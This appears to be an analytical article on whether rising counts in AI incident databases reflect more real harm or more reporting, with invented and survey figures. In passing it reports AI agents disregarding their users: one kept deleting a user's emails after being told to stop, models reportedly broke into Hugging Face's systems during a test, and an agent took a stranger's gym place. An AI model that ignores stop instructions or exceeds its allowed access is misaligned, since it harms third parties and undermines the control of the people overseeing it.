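| Economic harms, including gambling | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 109 | 148 |

Scams, political influence and sexual images made up 45% of the first batch and 43% of the second. Chatbot harms and errors in formal records, the groups most closely connected with tools like ChatGPT, made up 17% of the first and 20% of the second. Atherton's search of the Kosovo press supplied 14 of the 25 political cases in the second batch.

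A typical scam in the later batch used a deepfake video of Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, in a cryptocurrency fraud worth nearly $1 million that targeted an elderly person in Ontario in 2025. Atherton found the same method used with local doctors and journalists in fake advertisements for medical products in Albania, Kosovo and Bulgaria.

AI agents, which can take actions on a user's behalf, cause a different kind of incident. In February 2026, an agent called OpenClaw reportedly tried to delete the emails of Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, and continued after she told it to stop. Nobody intended to harm her, but the agent was dangerous because it had access to her account. A more serious case followed in July, when OpenAI models reportedly broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test.

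Agent and cybersecurity cases together made up only 7% of the May–July batch, and some of those involved criminals using AI to attack others. But if agents cause many more accidents like Yue's, the share of harm that people cause intentionally could fall again.

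## How much of the growth is more harm, and how much is more reporting?

Harm from AI almost certainly rose between 2024 and 2025, but nobody can say by how much. The 55% growth in the AI Incident Database (AIID) is a poor estimate because it combines changes in harm with changes in reporting and collection. A yearly count is the product of three factors:

recorded incidents = harmful events × chance that someone reports an event publicly × chance that a database finds and accepts the report

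The figures in this example are invented:

| Invented figures | Year 1 | Year 2 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful events | 10,000 | 12,000 | 20% |
| Chance of a public report | 10% | 11.5% | 15% |
| Chance that a database finds and accepts it | 20% | 22.4% | 12% |
| Recorded incidents | 200 | 309 | 55% |

Harm grows by 20%, but the count grows by about 55% because two other factors also grow, by 15% and 12% (1.20 × 1.15 × 1.12 ≈ 1.55). An outsider would struggle to notice either of those two increases.

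The number of harmful events depends on how much people use AI and how often each use does harm. Mengesha and colleagues argue that raw counts mix both of these with how likely people are to report harm.

A constant bias changes the size of the count but not its growth rate. The hypothetical database missed 98% of harmful events in the first year. If it had also missed 98% in the second year, its count would have grown by 20%, the same rate as the harmful events themselves.

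### The main biases

*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) notes that reporting to AIID and AIAAIC is voluntary and carries no incentive. Most cases therefore come from the press. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) expect news stories to favour events that are novel, emotive or clearly harmful, and to miss technical failures in which nobody dies. Reliance on the press lowers the number of recorded incidents, but it raises the recorded growth whenever newsrooms assign more reporters to AI.

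AIID's coverage leans towards English-language media and highly visible incidents, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). In July 2025, for example, antisemitic posts by the chatbot Grok drew sustained coverage, while influence operations in conflict regions drew little (AI Incident Database, 2025). This skew lowers the count for most of the world. Some AIID contributors now use machine translation to find cases reported in other languages, which adds to the growth in recorded incidents.

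Incident databases miss harms that stay private, which lowers their counts. A credit-scoring model might penalize people in certain postcodes for years without any applicant finding out. AI companies also know of far more misbehaviour than the public does. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected model behaviour, according to an Axios report quoted by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Many of those episodes probably harmed nobody, but the public can't check. The counts jump when lawsuits or leaks bring old cases to light.

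**Editors' time and funding.** According to Mengesha and colleagues, AIID had received 5,866 submissions by spring 2026, 84% of them from 123 named people. A shortage of editors holds down the number of recorded incidents. A grant for another editor would make that number grow faster, and losing an editor would slow its growth, regardless of any change in harm.

**Common harms may stop being news.** News outlets covered the first school where pupils made fake nude pictures of classmates, but they may not cover the hundredth. This lowers the recorded count and, unlike most of the other biases, also makes growth look slower, because a smaller share of incidents is covered as a harm spreads. Mengesha and colleagues recommend population surveys instead of incident counts for sexual deepfakes.

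AIM also has a bias in the other direction. It logs trend stories as well as single events, so more commentary about AI harm leads to more entries. In July 2026, for example, it recorded a "global surge" in AI fraud as one incident.

### What a search of Kosovo's press did to the count

Deliberate searches for incidents bring the recorded count closer to the true number, but they distort the trend. For example, AIID's search of local media in Kosovo added 15 incidents in mid-2026, including fake airport videos of diaspora voters supporting the politician Albin Kurti and other fake videos of voters opposing him.

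The search changed only the last factor in the formula. The videos already existed, and local journalists had already written about them.

New incidents of political influence rose from 16 in the February–April batch to 25 in the next. Without the Kosovo cases, they would have fallen to 11, although the earlier batch may have had similar clusters.

Atherton warns that such clusters don't measure how often harm occurs. Kosovo's 15 incidents are no basis for a global estimate (scaling them by population would give more than 60,000), because a country in the middle of an election campaign is not typical. The case does show that local media can report many incidents that are missing from the international record.

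### Do the databases confirm one another?

AIID and AIM both show a rise, but they are not independent evidence of one. Mengesha and colleagues think the two probably draw on many of the same sources. If newspapers print more stories about AI, both counts go up.

The databases still differ greatly in what they contain. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged AIID, AIAAIC and AIM. They used language models to screen AIM's records for actual harm, grouped records of the same event, and counted AIM's duplicates under the matching AIID or AIAAIC incident. The merged list has 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026, with 2,872 from AIID and AIAAIC together and the other 6,129 from AIM.

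About two thirds of the merged list therefore comes from AIM alone, so AIID's total is far below even the number of incidents that reach the news. AIM's site had roughly 17,500 entries at the time, many more than it added to the merged list, which suggests that most were hazards, repeats or cases that the other databases already had.

Epidemiologists sometimes use the overlap between two lists to estimate how many cases both have missed. That method works best when a case's chance of being on one list doesn't depend on whether it is on the other. The three AI incident databases don't meet this condition, because all three are likely to include an event that is big news and to miss one that no journalist covers.

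### Evidence from outside the counts

The OECD wrote on AIM's front page in July 2026 that incidents had "gone down as a share of all AI news". This fits the idea that journalists are writing more about AI in general, which would raise the number of reported incidents even if harm stayed the same. It counts against the idea that they have simply become more interested in stories about harm. It doesn't show that AI has become safer, because the share would also fall if coverage of product launches, share prices and funding rounds grew faster than coverage of incidents.

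**A survey of organizations.** The AI Index and the consultancy McKinsey asked business leaders in 2024 and 2025 whether their organizations had experienced AI incidents. The share that said yes was 8% in both years. Those that said yes also gave a number:

| Incidents per affected organization | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 42% | 29% |
| 3–5 | 30% | 50% |
| 6–9 | 13% | 13% |
| 10 or more | 11% | 8% |
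| Unknown | 5% | 0% |

This is weak evidence for the increase in incidents that Stanford HAI describes. The middle group's share grew, while the shares of the lowest and highest groups fell. If we take the midpoint of each range, and 12 for "10 or more", the average affected organization had about 4.3 incidents in 2024 and 4.4 in 2025.

The affected group is also small. The percentages for 2025 are consistent with as few as 38 organizations. If there were only 38, the 50% represents 19 of them, with a margin of error of about 16 points either way. The survey left out China and relied on what managers knew and were willing to admit. It also provides little information about the people whom scammers target with deepfakes, and those cases make up much of AIID's rise.

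The Loss of Control Observatory, a project of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, looks for AI systems that deceive users or disobey instructions. Instead of relying on news reports, it collects posts on X that include screenshots or links to shared chats. A language model scores each post from 0 to 9 for evidence of this behaviour, and the researchers count unique cases that score at least 5.

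Shaffer Shane and colleagues found 698 incidents between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. The monthly number rose from 65 to 319, a factor of 4.9. To check whether people were just talking about the subject more, the researchers also tracked all posts that seemed to be about such behaviour, which rose by a factor of 1.7, and negative posts about AI, which rose by a factor of 1.3.

This study is the best attempt so far to separate growth in incidents from growth in attention. More discussion alone doesn't explain the 4.9-fold rise in incidents, but the researchers acknowledge that the rise could reflect worse behaviour by AI systems, wider use of AI agents, or users posting better evidence. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, the minimum for inclusion, so a slightly stricter threshold would have removed about three quarters of the total.

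The Observatory then counted more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost double the June figure, according to findings it shared with the *Guardian* and reported in The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high as researchers warn* (2026). The researchers had already found 319 incidents in the 32 days to 12 March, so unless July was well above 300, much of the jump was a return to that earlier level after a quieter June.

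Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that most of the 2026 cases came from software developers and that most did no significant harm. In one case, an agent removed a stranger from the waiting list for a gym class so that its user could have the place. Few such cases would appear in AIID. AIM did record the Observatory's July total as a single entry, the OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026).

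### The missing denominator

Road safety statistics usually divide deaths by miles driven. AI incident counts have no equivalent measure of use to divide by, so a rise can't show whether AI is becoming more dangerous or only more common. The table compares AIID's growth with three measures of use that Mengesha and colleagues collected. The ChatGPT averages assume steady growth between the months with figures.

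| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID incidents, first counts | 233 | 362 | 1.6 times |
| Character.AI monthly users | 28 million | 45 million | 1.6 times |
| US adults using chatbots for health information | about 16% | 32% | 2 times |
| ChatGPT weekly users, yearly average | about 215 million | about 575 million | 2.7 times |

The change in the incident rate depends on which product's user count is the denominator. Incidents per Character.AI user barely changed, while incidents per ChatGPT user fell by about 40%. Neither rate means much, because most of the incidents didn't involve either product.

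Each kind of harm needs its own measure of how much the technology is used. For robotaxis, the measure is miles driven. Waymo's running total rose from 100 million driverless miles in July 2025 to more than 200 million in February 2026. For wrongful arrests, it would be the number of facial recognition searches by police. For deepfake scams, it would be the number of attempts, which is hard to count because criminals don't publish it.

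Mengesha and colleagues tried to measure trends in deepfake scams and cyberattacks but concluded that the data didn't allow it. Malicious use accounts for roughly two thirds of AIID's rise since 2022, so most of the growth is in a category with no usable denominator.

The researchers made more progress on chatbots and self-harm. They tried to estimate how many conversations in the United States involved a chatbot that encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They combined estimates of the number of chatbot users with OpenAI's published data on the share of its users who show signs of suicidal planning and on how often its models respond badly.

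| Chatbots and self-harm | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching AIM entries | 8 | 77 | 9.6 times |
| AIM cases without duplicates and trend stories | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| Matching AIID entries | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Estimated conversations on the subject | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |

The number of database entries grew several times faster than the estimated harm, but the entries covered almost none of that harm. By these estimates, the total number of harmful conversations rose even though the share of conversations that went wrong fell from 60% to about 33%.

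The estimates are rough because they apply ChatGPT's figures to every chatbot and depend on OpenAI's assessment of its own models. OpenAI measured bad responses on especially challenging conversations, so applying those rates to all conversations about suicide probably overstates the harm in both years. When the researchers simulated the uncertainty, 59% of the runs showed wider use with less harm per use, 10% showed harm per use rising, and the rest were inconclusive.

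### Two readings of the rise

Growth in use is one reason to think the rise in recorded incidents reflects more real harm. If use grew by a factor of 1.6 to 2.7, harm per use would have had to fall by roughly 40% to 60% to keep total harm level. The self-harm estimates suggest that safety can improve that quickly, but even in that case total harm rose. There is less reason to expect such an improvement for scams and sexual deepfakes, because the people using the tools intend the harm and better tools help them cause it.

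The evidence that more attention and collection contributed to the growth is also strong. One editor, out of curiosity, more than doubled the number of entries in one of AIID's categories in three months. AIM's self-harm entries grew almost tenfold while the estimated harm grew by 70%. The share of organizations reporting incidents didn't change.

These arguments are compatible. Growth in use is good evidence that harm increased, but the evidence on collection shows that the rise in the counts is not a reliable measure of how much. True growth could even exceed 55% for harms that have become too ordinary to report.

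Safety reporting in other fields has the same difficulty. Britain's Yellow Card scheme lets patients report suspected reactions to medicines, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that these reports are useful even though nobody can verify each one. A sudden increase in reports about a drug is a reason to investigate it, but publicity could also have caused the increase. *From Incidents to Insights* notes that incident reporting helped improve safety in aviation, which is AIID's model. Because AIID has the same goal, an increase in its reports is partly a sign of success.

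### What mandatory reporting adds

Legal duties to report incidents could make reporting depend much less on the press, but so far they have added little to the public record.

The EU AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems to national authorities, and those involving the most powerful general-purpose models to the EU's AI Office. The deadlines range from 2 to 15 days. But no rule requires the authorities to combine or publish these reports, according to Mengesha and colleagues, and the legal definition of "serious" leaves out many harms. California's law on frontier AI and a New York law that takes effect in 2027 cover only a few developers and the most severe events, and neither requires public disclosure.

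American securities law requires public disclosure only of risks that matter to investors. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the filings of the companies involved. In half of the cases, the company disclosed that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next regular filing. Companies themselves had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

Better data exist for self-driving cars. American regulators require companies to report crashes that involve automated driving, and Mengesha and colleagues class vehicle crash filings as the most reliable kind of evidence. Researchers can divide the reported crashes by miles driven to get a crash rate. If European authorities began to publish their serious-incident reports, researchers could try to calculate similar rates for other AI systems, although the public databases would probably show a jump that year whether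 or not harm had increased.
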